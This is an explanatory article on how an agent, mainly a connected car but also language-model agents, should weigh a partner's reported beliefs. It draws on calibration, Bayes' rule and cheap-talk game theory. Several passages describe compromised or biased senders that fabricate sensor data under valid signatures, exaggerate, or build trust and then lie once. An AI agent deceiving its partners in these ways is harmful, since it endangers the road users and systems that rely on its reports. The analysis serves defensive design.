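# Trusting another agent's reported beliefs during real-time joint action

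## What a partner's report is and how it can mislead

Agents that act together depend on information they did not gather themselves. A car can get the positions of road users from other cars or from roadside sensors. A language-model agent can take an answer from another such agent and build on it. The sender is the agent that makes a report, the receiver is the agent that must act on it, and a report is anything the sender passes on about the world or about its own plans. The receiver often has to act before it can fully check the report, which may be false by accident or by design. Economics, vehicle security, forecasting research and recent experiments with language models each address part of this problem.

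### A junction with a blocked view

A car approaches a junction at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A parked van hides the crossing. Another vehicle, which can see past the van, reports either "pedestrian" or "clear", and the car stops or drives on.

Engineers call this cooperative perception, or collaborative perception. The case studies in *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) include almost the same scene, in which a pedestrian walks in front of a black vehicle that blocks the view from a red vehicle trying to pass. A good report can help a lot. In *CooperDrive*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) drove two Toyota minivans with laser scanners and radios through junctions with blocked views, where the hidden road users were other vehicles. Adding the partner's detections to those from the car's own sensors raised the planner's shortest predicted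 time to a collision from 2.05 to 6.62 seconds and cut the share of planning steps that broke a safety constraint from 18% to 2%.

The experimenters ran both minivans, so nobody in these tests had a reason to lie. Even so, their system gives less weight to a partner's detection if it is old, has low confidence, or comes from a less trusted source. The paper does not explain how a car should set its level of trust in a source.

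### What a partner can send

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages of processing at which vehicles can share perception. A vehicle can send raw sensor data, such as a laser scanner's point cloud. It can send feature maps, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to a detection. Or it can send its conclusions, usually a box around each object. Sending conclusions saves bandwidth. Qu and colleagues needed 0.09 megabits per second for theirs, against more than 660 for methods that share features. But a receiver that gets only a box can't run its own detector on the sender's data, as it could with raw points. It can only accept the box, discount it or compare it with something else.

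A report can also include a probability. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to pass on an answer, their reasoning and a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the answer is correct. Without the number, the next agent must decide from the text alone whether to trust the answer or search again. Finally, a report can state an intention, such as "I will yield". No sensor can confirm an intention at the time, because its truth depends on what the sender does afterwards.

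A number in a message can look like a probability without being one. The collective perception standard from ETSI (2023), the European telecommunications standards body, lets a sender attach a quality score from 0 to 15 to each object. The score averages three ratings: how confident the detector has been lately, how regularly it has found the object, and how long the sender has known about it. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in every frame with a steady confidence of 0.9. With the default settings, the score is 9 at first sight and 14 a second and a half later, though the detector's confidence has not changed. A receiver would therefore be wrong to read 9 out of 15 as a 60% chance of a pedestrian.

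A report that an area is clear is harder to support than a report of a pedestrian. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that ordinary object detectors give a confidence for each object they find but no probability that the remaining space is empty. The ETSI format does have a field for the sender's confidence that it would detect objects and free space within a region, and a receiver can use it to work out which areas the sender could not see. The mere absence of a reported object is much weaker evidence that an area is clear. Under the default rules, a sender leaves out objects that score 3 or less. It may also leave a known pedestrian out of several messages in a row, because it need only repeat pedestrians about every half second, in which time the car travels 7.5 metres.

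### Four sources of error

The simplest source is noise. The sender's detector misses a pedestrian in the rain, or takes a signpost for one.

A report can mislead if the confidence attached to it is poorly calibrated. A sender is calibrated if events to which it gives probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. For example, when a calibrated detector gives scores of 0.8, it is right in about 80% of cases (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Raw scores from neural networks are often poorly calibrated. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network judging whether an image contained a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1.

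Noise and poor calibration are different problems, and a well-calibrated report can still be noisy or uninformative. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes work by Kuzucu and colleagues on foggy street scenes, in which refitting a detector's scores made them match its reliability more closely but did not make it better at locating objects in fog. If a pedestrian is on the crossing one time in a thousand, a sender that always reports 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but tells the car nothing it did not already know.

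Calibration also varies with the design of the detector. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that lightweight YOLO detectors, which find objects in a single pass, kept a low calibration error in bad weather, while two-stage and transformer-based detectors showed larger gaps between confidence and correctness outside their training conditions. A receiver that does not know which detector its partner runs therefore can't easily tell how much to trust a confidence score of 0.8 on a wet night. Software agents have a similar problem. Fan and colleagues note that the agent receiving a confidence score uses it automatically, so a miscalibrated score can systematically bias that agent's decisions.

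A sender may also know the truth but have a motive to mislead. If the other vehicle wants to cross the junction first, for example, it could report "pedestrian" to hold the car back. The sender's bias is the gap between the action it wants the receiver to take and the action that is best for the receiver. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send, non-binding and impossible to check. The size of the bias limits how much such messages can convey.

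The last source is a compromised sender, one under an attacker's control. The attacker may want a crash or a traffic jam for its own sake, and may commit data fabrication by sending invented or altered sensor data through the vehicle's valid channel. To the receiver, this can look just like a broken sensor. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) uses "misbehaving entity" for any station that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether it is faulty or an attacker. The cause may hardly matter for the immediate decision, but it matters for the next message, because repeated reports tend to average out random noise but not an attacker's falsehoods.

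### What a signature establishes

Vehicle networks already have strong protection against outsiders. Each enrolled vehicle holds certificates and signs its messages, and receivers check the signature before they act. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) reports that in one spoofing case, from stress tests of messages between aerial vehicles, receivers with authentication rejected all 166,744 invalid messages. With authentication switched off, they accepted 163,874 invalid ones.

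A certificate shows that its holder has permission to send a certain type of message. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) states plainly that the signature system cannot determine whether a reported pedestrian exists. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker changes the data before the vehicle puts it in a protected message. The message reporting an invented pedestrian therefore carries a genuine signature.

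A car that notices a false message can send the evidence to an authority, which may revoke the sender's certificate. Under the ETSI procedure for misbehaviour, the car sends the evidence when it next has a suitable connection and does not wait for a verdict. Reporting may protect other drivers later, but the car at the junction still has to decide for itself whether to trust the message.

### The time available

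*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) reports that shared perception runs at 10 to 20 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds. The system that Qu and colleagues built already took 89 milliseconds on average to get from sensing to a plan, without testing whether the partner was honest. *SALT-V* (2025) reports that verifying one standard signature takes 2 milliseconds, so verifying fifty in sequence would fill a 100-millisecond cycle before the car had examined the content of any message.

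Medam proposes giving the car 10 milliseconds to accept, drop, quarantine or escalate a message, and a roadside unit up to 50 milliseconds for the doubtful cases. The design comes without experiments, but these limits give a fair idea of how little checking fits into one cycle. The car can wait for further cycles, but it travels up to 1.5 metres during each one.

### How far a report should move the receiver

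Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after a report. Its odds form is the easiest to use at a junction. Let $H$ be "a pedestrian is on the crossing" and $R$ the report. Bayes' rule for $H$ is $P(H\mid R)=P(R\mid H)P(H)/P(R)$, and the rule for "not $H$" has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes $P(R)$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid R)}{P(\text{not }H\mid R)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(R\mid H)}{P(R\mid \text{not }H)}$$

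The odds that a claim is true after a partner reports it equal the odds before the report times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a pedestrian is on this crossing one time in a thousand, so the odds are 1 to 999. Suppose also that the other vehicle reports "pedestrian" 90% of the time when somebody is there and 1% of the time when nobody is. The likelihood ratio of a "pedestrian" report is 0.90/0.01, or 90, which raises the odds to 90 to 999, a probability of about 8.3%. Pedestrians are so rare here that a "pedestrian" report from an honest and rather good detector is false about eleven times in twelve. A "clear" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, and cuts the probability of a pedestrian to about one in ten thousand.

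All four sources of error act through this ratio. A noisier detector misses more pedestrians or raises more false alarms, which brings the ratio closer to 1. Poor calibration leads the receiver to use the wrong ratio. A sender that reports "pedestrian" whenever it wants the car to wait does so equally often whether or not anyone is crossing, so its ratio is exactly 1 and the car should ignore it. An attacker can reverse the evidence by sending "clear" mainly when somebody is there.

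### When to stop

Whether 8.3% is enough to stop for depends on what the mistakes cost. Take the cost of a needless stop as the unit:

| | Pedestrian present | Crossing empty |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 0 | 1 |
| Car drives on | 100 | 0 |

If $p$ is the probability of a pedestrian, stopping costs $1-p$ on average and driving on costs $100p$. Stopping is cheaper when $1-p<100p$, that is, when

$$p>\frac{1}{101}\approx 0.0099$$

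This is the action threshold, the probability above which a precaution does less harm, on average, than going ahead. In odds, it is 1 to 100. The 100 is only illustrative, and setting the harm of a collision at 1,000 would lower the threshold to 1/1001. The 1 is also on the low side, since a hard stop can cause a rear-end collision.

Which lie is more dangerous to the receiver depends on what it would have done without a report. At the quiet crossing, the car would drive on, because the 0.1% chance of a pedestrian is below the threshold for stopping. A report of "pedestrian" raises the chance to 8.3%, so the car should stop, although the report is probably false. A false "clear" leaves the car no worse off than if it had no partner. At a school gate, where the chance of a pedestrian is 2%, the car would stop without a report. A "clear" that it takes as honest lowers the chance to about 0.2%,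 and the car drives on. If that report is false, it can cause a collision that the car would have avoided alone.

The relative harms given above also apply to filters that discard suspicious messages. Medam objects that a system which drops a real emergency alert to keep out a fake one has only swapped one failure for another. If each discarded message would have decided whether the car stopped, the filter has to block more than a hundred false warnings for every genuine one it loses to do more good than harm.

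A threshold near 1% also causes problems when senders report only conclusions. If a detector reports only objects it detects with at least, say, 50% confidence, the car won't learn of a possible object at 5%, even though it ought to stop for one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that Oksuz and colleagues tested one detector on road images from a different dataset and found that, at its chosen cut-off, it erred mostly by missing objects. Sending the probability would let the receiver, which bears the consequences of a mistake, choose the cut-off. But the probability must then be well calibrated around 1%, and a good average calibration score can hide large errors there.

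The receiver must first judge how much a message can convey, given what the sender wants and how such senders behave in practice. It then updates its beliefs based on the report and combines it with reports from others, some of whom may be lying. Next it chooses what to verify before the deadline. For vehicles, this includes checking whether any shared sensor data was fabricated and, if so, who sent it. The receiver then acts, often before anyone has confirmed the report, and must keep a false report from spreading to partners who rely on its messages.

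## Working out how much a message can convey, given what the partner wants

A partner that wants the car to stop whether or not there is a pedestrian conveys nothing by reporting "pedestrian", while one that wants exactly what the car wants has no reason to misreport. Many partners fall between the two. Suppose the other vehicle is waiting to pull out and can see a queue of traffic that the van hides from the car. It wants the car to brake a little harder than the queue requires, to open a gap, but not so hard that the car stops in the gap. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a free and uncheckable message can convey in a case like this.

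### One sender with a known bias

Let the state $\theta$ be the best amount of braking for the car, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), with every value equally likely. The sender sees $\theta$ and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and brakes by an amount $a$. The receiver's loss is $(a-\theta)^2$ and the sender's is $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so the sender always wants $b$ more braking than is best for the receiver. Both know $b$ and the probability distribution of $\theta$. Neither can commit to a strategy in advance, so the receiver chooses the braking that minimizes its expected loss given the message, and the sender chooses the message that leads to the braking it likes best. In an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

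An exact number cannot be credible here. If the receiver believed the number, the sender would report $\theta+b$. As Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, if the receiver subtracted a discount $c$ from every claim, the sender would add $b+c$. They explain that vague messages avoid this problem. When the receiver responds to only a few distinct messages, the next higher message may cause so much extra braking that the sender prefers the lower one. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true state.

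The lengths of the intervals follow from what the sender does at a boundary. Let $\theta_{n-1}$, $\theta_n$ and $\theta_{n+1}$ be three neighbouring boundaries. All states are equally likely, so the receiver's best response to each message is the midpoint of its interval. A sender that sees exactly $\theta_n$ must be indifferent between the two messages. If it strictly preferred one, so would senders in states just across the boundary, and the boundary would be in the wrong place. This sender's ideal action, $\theta_n+b$, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

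$$\theta_n+b=\frac12\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2}+\frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n=(\theta_n-\theta_{n-1})+4b$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it, so messages are least precise at the end of the scale towards which the sender exaggerates. For example, a partner that wants the car to brake harder gives it more information by reporting that little braking is needed than by reporting that a lot is needed.

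The same rule limits the number of intervals. If there are $N$ of them and the first has length $w$, their lengths add up to $Nw+2bN(N-1)$, which must equal 1. Since $w$ must be positive, $N$ intervals fit only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. Solving for $N$ gives the maximum, which is the smallest integer not below

$$-\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1+\frac2b}$$

For $b=0.12$ this expression is about 1.6, so the sender can use at most two messages. The two intervals have lengths $w$ and $w+0.48$, or 0.26 and 0.74. The car brakes by 0.13 on "light" and by 0.63 on "heavy". A sender at the boundary, 0.26, would like the car to brake by 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each of those amounts.

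The receiver's expected loss is the variance of the state remaining after the message. The state falls in an interval of length $L$ with probability $L$ and has variance $L^2/12$ within it, so the loss is $(0.26^3+0.74^3)/12$, or about 0.035. With no message, it would be $1/12$, or about 0.083. Two crude messages from a partner with a known bias therefore remove more than half of the receiver's loss. Two messages that split the range into equal halves would cut it to 0.021.

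| Bias $b$ | Most messages possible | Interval lengths | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

Two intervals fit only if $4b<1$, so messages convey nothing once $b$ reaches 1/4. At $b=1/4$, even a sender that sees $\theta=0$ gains nothing by revealing it. The sender wants braking of 0.25, which is exactly halfway between the 0 it would get by telling the truth and the 0.5 the receiver would choose with no information.

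The bias hurts the sender as well. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus $b^2$. At $b=0.12$, the sender loses about 0.050 with two messages and 0.098 with none. If the sender could bind itself to report $\theta$ exactly, its loss would be only $b^2$, or 0.014. A vehicle maker might therefore gain from fixing an honest reporting rule in software. Receivers would have to be able to confirm that the vehicle had the rule and could not override it, because an unverified promise of honesty is itself cheap talk.

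The receiver could also hand over the decision and brake as much as the sender asks. Its loss would then be $b^2$ too, less than half of what it loses when it interprets the two messages for itself. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites a result by Dessein that, in this model, handing over the decision beats cheap talk whenever the bias is small enough for talk to convey anything. The result depends on the receiver being right about the bias, and a car that obeys its partner has no protection if the partner is an attacker.

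### Babbling and the choice between equilibria

Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which messages mean nothing. If the receiver ignores whatever it hears, the sender may as well send noise, and if the sender sends noise, the receiver is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin consider this an absurd prediction when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the claim. In their view, cheap talk can fail because listeners don't believe it, but not because they don't understand it. For vehicles, a message standard such as ETSI's serves as the shared language by fixing what each field means, but the receiver still has to ask why the sender filled in the field as it did.

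Wolitzky gives the zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses, as a case where every equilibrium leaves both sides exactly as well off as babbling would. The receiver can ignore the messages, so the sender cannot make it worse off than if it had heard nothing, and the sender can send noise, so it never has to make the receiver better off. If a receiver knows that a message comes from an attacker bent on harming it, the message is worthless but harmless. Such a message is dangerous when the receiver doesn't know the sender's intent.

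Between these extremes a game usually has several equilibria. With $b=0.12$, both babbling and the two-message equilibrium are possible. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the sender learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Wolitzky describes another argument for this equilibrium, from work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. Suppose a sender in the lowest state could prove that it is in that state. In a plausible equilibrium it should not gain from the proof, because an upward-biased sender that reports the lowest state ought to be believed without one. Babbling fails this test at $b=0.12$. A sender in state 0 wants braking of 0.12, so it prefers the 0 that would follow a proof to the 0.5 that follows babbling. The two-message equilibrium passes because the sender already gets 0.13, which is closer to 0.12 than 0 is. In the uniform-quadratic model, only the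 equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

It is not always safe to assume the most informative equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin describe a job interview in which the applicant knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She earns 3 if the employer hires her as a manager to choose the task herself, but only 2 if the employer knows the answer and hires her just to do the task. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the answer, but only if the employer treats "I won't say" as if it named one of the tasks. In practice she would keep quiet, and the employer would hire her as a manager rather than guess, because it would lose more from the wrong task than it would gain from the right one.

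### Why a second dimension can help

A sender that cannot credibly report how good an option is may still be able to credibly report which option is better. Wolitzky illustrates this with an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, and a buyer wants at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and only the seller knows both values. The buyer also has an alternative to buying, worth a random amount between 0 and 1 that only the buyer knows. The seller earns 1 from selling either good.

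A seller with only one good to rate would always praise it. The buyer would ignore the praise, expect a value of 1/2 and buy with probability 1/2. With two goods, the seller can say which is better. The better one has an expected value of 2/3, so the buyer buys it with probability 2/3. The seller has no reason to name the wrong good, because naming either one is equally likely to lead to a sale. The buyer's expected payoff also rises, from 0.625 to about 0.722.

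Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved a general version. If the state has at least two dimensions, the receiver's best action is its estimate of the state, and the sender's payoff depends continuously on the action but not on the state, then there is always an equilibrium that conveys something. In two dimensions, the proof uses a line through a point inside the set of possible states. The sender says which side of the line the true state is on, and the receiver responds with the average state on that side. The sender may prefer one response to the other, but rotating the line by 180 degrees swaps the two sides and reverses that preference. At some angle in between, the sender must be indifferent, so it can answer honestly.

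Similarly, a vehicle that always wants the car to brake might be unreliable about how serious a hazard is but reliable about whether it is on the left or the right. This works only if the car brakes equally hard for both. If it brakes harder for hazards on the left, the vehicle will report hazards there wherever they are. More generally, Wolitzky regards the robustness of such equilibria as an open question. The sender tells the truth only because it is exactly indifferent between responses, so a slight private preference for one could decide what it says.

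### Announcing a plan

A sender can change its plan after announcing it, unlike the facts considered so far. Farrell and Rabin use two tests for such announcements. A message is self-committing if the sender does best by carrying out the plan when it expects the receiver to believe the message. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true.

"I will yield" passes both tests at an ordinary junction. A driver who expects the other to go will want to wait, and a driver who means to go does not want the other to expect a clear road, because both would then enter at once. "I am going first" also passes. But if both vehicles announce this at the same moment, the messages do not settle who goes first, even though each would be credible alone. Farrell and Rabin note that a rigid convention may do better than talk when it is unclear who gets to speak, and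 priority rules at junctions are conventions of this kind. The tests also assume that the sender wants to avoid a crash, so they do not rule out an attacker who announces "I will yield" and then drives on to cause one.

Other promises fail both tests. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by making less effort whatever the other does, so the promise "I will make an effort" conveys nothing. The sender would want the partner to believe it whether or not it was true, and would not keep it.

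The disputed case is the stag hunt, in which two players gain most by acting together but each has a safe alternative. Imagine two vehicles side by side, each of which needs the other's lane. They can start a swap together or wait for gaps to appear. With the payoffs that Farrell and Rabin use, sender first and receiver second:

| | Receiver starts the swap | Receiver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Sender starts the swap | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
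| Sender waits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If the receiver thinks the sender will start with probability $p$, the receiver expects to earn $9p$ by starting and $8p+7(1-p)$ by waiting. Starting is better only if $p$ is above 7/8. "I will start" is self-committing, since a sender that expects the receiver to start earns 9 by starting and 8 by waiting. But it is not self-signalling. A sender that secretly means to wait also wants the receiver to believe the message, because the sender then earns 8 instead of 7.

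Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to play the better outcome in such a game therefore conveys no information about what the players will do. Farrell replied, as quoted in Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), that this depends on whether the sender has already chosen its move when it sends the message. If it has, Aumann is right, because the sender wants the receiver to believe the same thing whichever move it chose. If it chooses afterwards, the message can change its choice, because a sender that expects the receiver to act on the message does best by doing what it said. Farrell considered this second case unclear, and experimental results are mixed. Charness found far more coordination when the message came before the choice, while Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found agreements fragile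 in games of the kind Aumann described.

A vehicle's planning software may fix a trajectory and then broadcast it, or it may broadcast a proposal and plan only after the partner replies. Farrell's defence applies only to the proposal, so a receiver that knows which design its partner uses has some reason to weigh the two kinds of message differently.

### When lying has a price

Lying often has drawbacks for the liar. Kartik lists three: someone may audit the claim later and punish a false one, fabricating evidence takes effort, and people dislike lying. The first applies to vehicles, which can lose their certificates for sending false messages. The second probably does too, because a convincing false point cloud takes more work to fabricate than a false number.

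Kartik extends Crawford and Sobel's model with a penalty for misreporting the state. Each message $m$ now literally means "the state is $m$", and a sender that claims $m$ in state $\theta$ loses $k(m-\theta)^2$ on top of its usual loss. With $k=1$, overstating the state by some amount adds the same loss as an action that far from the sender's ideal.

Suppose that senders in different states make different claims, so that the receiver can work back from each claim to the state. Let $m(\theta)$ be the claim made in state $\theta$. A sender in state $\theta$ that makes the claim belonging to a slightly higher state gets slightly more braking and pays for a slightly bigger lie. In equilibrium the gain and the cost must balance:

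$$b=k\,\bigl(m(\theta)-\theta\bigr)\,m'(\theta)$$

Since $b$ and $k$ are positive and claims rise with the state, $m(\theta)$ must exceed $\theta$, which means that senders exaggerate. The receiver expects this and discounts their claims, so it isn't fooled. Senders still have to exaggerate, because the receiver would discount an honest claim too and underestimate the state. But claims cannot go above 1, which limits how far senders can exaggerate. Above some cutoff state, their claims bunch at the top of the scale, and the receiver can no longer tell all of these senders apart.

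With a bias of $b=0.3$, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and $k=1$, Kartik's equations give a cutoff of about 0.60. The receiver learns the state exactly when it is below the cutoff, but above it every sender claims 1 and the receiver brakes by 0.80. The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.083 under cheap talk to about 0.005. A sender in state 0.5 claims 0.78, which the receiver correctly reads as 0.5. If the sender had truthfully claimed 0.5, the receiver would have read it as about 0.26.

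That last figure shows a risk in mixed traffic, where some senders exaggerate and others are honest. A car that discounts every partner's report as if it were exaggerated will brake too little when an honest vehicle reports a serious hazard.

In this model, talk is informative whenever $b$ is less than $k+1/4$, so any penalty for lying extends the range of biases at which the receiver can learn something. As $k$ falls towards zero, nearly all senders make the highest claim, and the receiver learns only what it could have learned from cheap talk. As $k$ grows, claims approach the truth and the case for handing the decision to the sender weakens. Kartik's calculations show that once $k$ is at least 1/4, the receiver does better at every bias by interpreting claims itself.

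Kartik also shows that gullible receivers can have a similar effect to a fine. Suppose that no message carries a fine, but a fraction $q$ of receivers take every claim literally. A wild exaggeration would make those receivers brake harder than even the sender wants, which acts like a fine with $k=q/(1-q)$. If one receiver in five is gullible, $k$ is 0.25. However, the claim with the smallest penalty is $\theta+b$ instead of the truth, because $\theta+b$ makes a gullible receiver do exactly what the sender wants.

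### Paying for an honest probability

When the report is a probability, a designer can set the price of lying with a scoring rule, which pays the sender according to how its stated probability compares with what happened. Under a quadratic rule of strength $k$, a sender that reports $r$ loses $k(1-r)^2$ if the event occurs and $kr^2$ if it does not. Suppose it also gains $s$ for each unit of probability it reports, because a higher number makes the car more likely to give way. If its true belief is $p$, its expected payoff is

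$$-k\left[p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2\right]+sr$$

The derivative with respect to $r$ is $-2k(r-p)+s$. Setting it to zero gives the best report:

$$r=p+\frac{s}{2k}$$

A sender with no outside stake reports exactly what it believes. An outside stake makes it shift every report by the same amount, except that reports cannot go below 0 or above 1. A receiver that knows $s$ and $k$ can subtract the shift and recover $p$. The sender has no reason to exaggerate further in response, because it still gains $s$ for each extra unit of reported probability.

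The limits at 0 and 1 matter a great deal for rare events. Suppose the sender wants the car to keep moving, so $s$ is negative and the sender shifts its report down by 0.02. Every belief from 0 to 0.02 then produces a report of 0, so the car gets the same report at the quiet crossing, where it should drive on, as at the school gate, where it should stop.

A quadratic rule is also weak when a small change in the reported probability triggers a large change in behaviour. The expected penalty for reporting $r$ when the true belief is $p$ is $k(r-p)^2$. With the losses used earlier, the car stops once the probability of a pedestrian passes 1/101. A sender that is sure the crossing is empty can push a trusting car over this threshold for an expected penalty of $k/10{,}201$. If the sender gains 1 from stopping the car, the designer must set $k$ above 10,201 to deter it. The designer can apply the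 rule only if somebody later finds out whether there was a pedestrian.

### What changes on the road

All these results assume that the receiver knows what the sender wants. Farrell and Rabin describe the bias as known to both players, and in Kartik's model everything except the state is common knowledge. But a car that meets an unfamiliar vehicle does not know whether that vehicle is in a hurry, has time to spare or is under an attacker's control.

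The two-message example shows what a wrong guess costs. Suppose the receiver assumes a bias of 0.12 and so brakes by 0.13 on "light" and 0.63 on "heavy", while the sender picks whichever response suits its real aim:

| What the sender really wants | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.12 more braking, as assumed | 0.035 |
| 0.30 more | 0.073 |
| 0.38 more, or anything above that | 0.100 |
| The largest possible error | 0.292 |
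| (No message at all) | 0.083 |

Underestimating an ordinary bias does limited damage. Even a sender that always sends "heavy" leaves the receiver only slightly worse off than no message would. But an attacker that sends "light" when heavy braking is needed, and "heavy" when it is not, makes the receiver's loss three and a half times what it would be with no message. If more than about 19% of senders were such attackers and the rest had the assumed bias, a receiver that kept responding as if every sender had that bias would do better to ignore all messages.

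Doubt about a partner's motives also undermines promises. In the lane-swap table, the receiver should cooperate only if the probability that the partner will cooperate is above 7/8. If more than one partner in eight never cooperates, the receiver should wait even if all the others keep their word. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups that meet repeatedly in a stag hunt, where either group may be a "bad" type that always chooses conflict. In its basic model, messages that don't lower the sender's payoff convey nothing, because bad types send them too. A message that does lower the sender's payoff can help, but only if the reduction is within a certain range. If it is too small, bad types copy the message until it stops persuading anyone, and if it is too large, nobody sends the message.

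The second assumption is that both sides start from the same probabilities. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. The sender reports only whether the state is in the lower or the upper pair. If all four states are equally likely, the receiver responds with 1/8 or 5/8. A sender in state 1/4 wants 7/16, which is closer to 5/8, so it lies and the scheme fails. If instead 1/4 is nine times as likely as 0, and 3/4 nine times as likely as 1/2, the responses become 0.225 and 0.725. The same sender now prefers the lower response and tells the truth. Its honesty therefore depends on what it thinks the receiver already believes. Two vehicles from different makers, with different maps and accident data, may well disagree about how common pedestrians are at a given crossing, and neither may know that they disagree.

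The models of Crawford and Sobel and of Kartik also allow only one message and one action. Vehicles exchange reports many times a second, so a sender can watch the receiving car begin to respond and then adjust what it claims. Repetition can give a sender a reason to be honest, if being caught in a lie reduces its influence over later decisions. But an attacker can also send true reports until the car trusts it, then lie once, when the lie does the most harm. The record that later partners rely on may also be wrong. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, each player remembers only whether its last opponent seemed to cooperate, and sometimes misremembers. When costly messages occasionally become public, one visible success can lock both groups into peace, and one visible failure can lock them into permanent distrust.

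## Predicting what people and language models will report when interests differ

Real senders usually reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts, so a receiver that treats every claim from a biased partner as a coarse hint will discard useful information. The receiver could instead learn how much the partner exaggerates, subtract that amount and act on the result. Whether this is safe depends on why senders reveal so much and how easily they could stop.

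### What people do

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) turned Crawford and Sobel's model into a game played mostly by UCLA undergraduates. A computer drew a state from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender chose a number to report, or a set of numbers from which the computer picked one at random. The receiver saw only the resulting number and chose an action from 1 to 9. For state $s$ and action $a$, the receiver earned $110-10|s-a|^{1.4}$ points. The sender's formula replaced $s$ with $s+d$, where $d$ is the bias. No two people played together more than once, and both players saw the true state after each round.

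At a bias of 0.5, the sender can credibly report the exact state. At 1.2 it can only separate 1 and 3 from the higher numbers, and at 2 it can only separate 1 from the rest. At 4 it can convey nothing, so the receiver should choose 5 whatever it hears. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what happened:

| Bias | Correlation of state and message: theory | Observed | Correlation of message and action: theory | Observed | Receiver's average points: theory | Observed |
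|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But wherever theory predicts that the sender will hide something, senders revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than predicted. Economists call this overcommunication.

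At a bias of 4, receivers would have earned more by ignoring every message. The messages did contain information, but receivers misinterpreted them. After a report of 5, the state averaged 3.25, yet receivers chose 4.3 on average. The state was lower on average after a report of 5 than after a report of 3, because many senders who saw a 1 added the bias and reported 5.

Cai and Wang also tested two simple explanations for overcommunication. One was inexperience, but over 31 rounds at a bias of 4 they found no trend towards the equilibrium. The correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. The other was deference to a sender who knows more. When the experimenters replaced the sender's information with a random draw 10% of the time, the correlation at a bias of 4 was still 0.35. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication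 among Taiwanese subjects in a related game.

### Why people reveal so much

One explanation is that people dislike lying. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) cite an experiment by Gneezy in which people were less willing to take a gain at someone else's expense if they had to lie to get it.

The other explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who expects belief adds the bias to the state. A receiver who expects that subtracts it again. A sender who expects subtraction exaggerates even more, which at a bias of 4 means always reporting 9, and a receiver who expects that ignores the message. Cai and Wang looked for these habits among the 32 people who played 31 rounds at a bias of 4, and assigned a person to a habit if it fitted more than 60% of their choices:

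| Senders | People | Receivers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the truth | 2 | Believe the report | 3 |
| Add the bias, up to a maximum of 9 | 8 | Subtract the bias | 3 |
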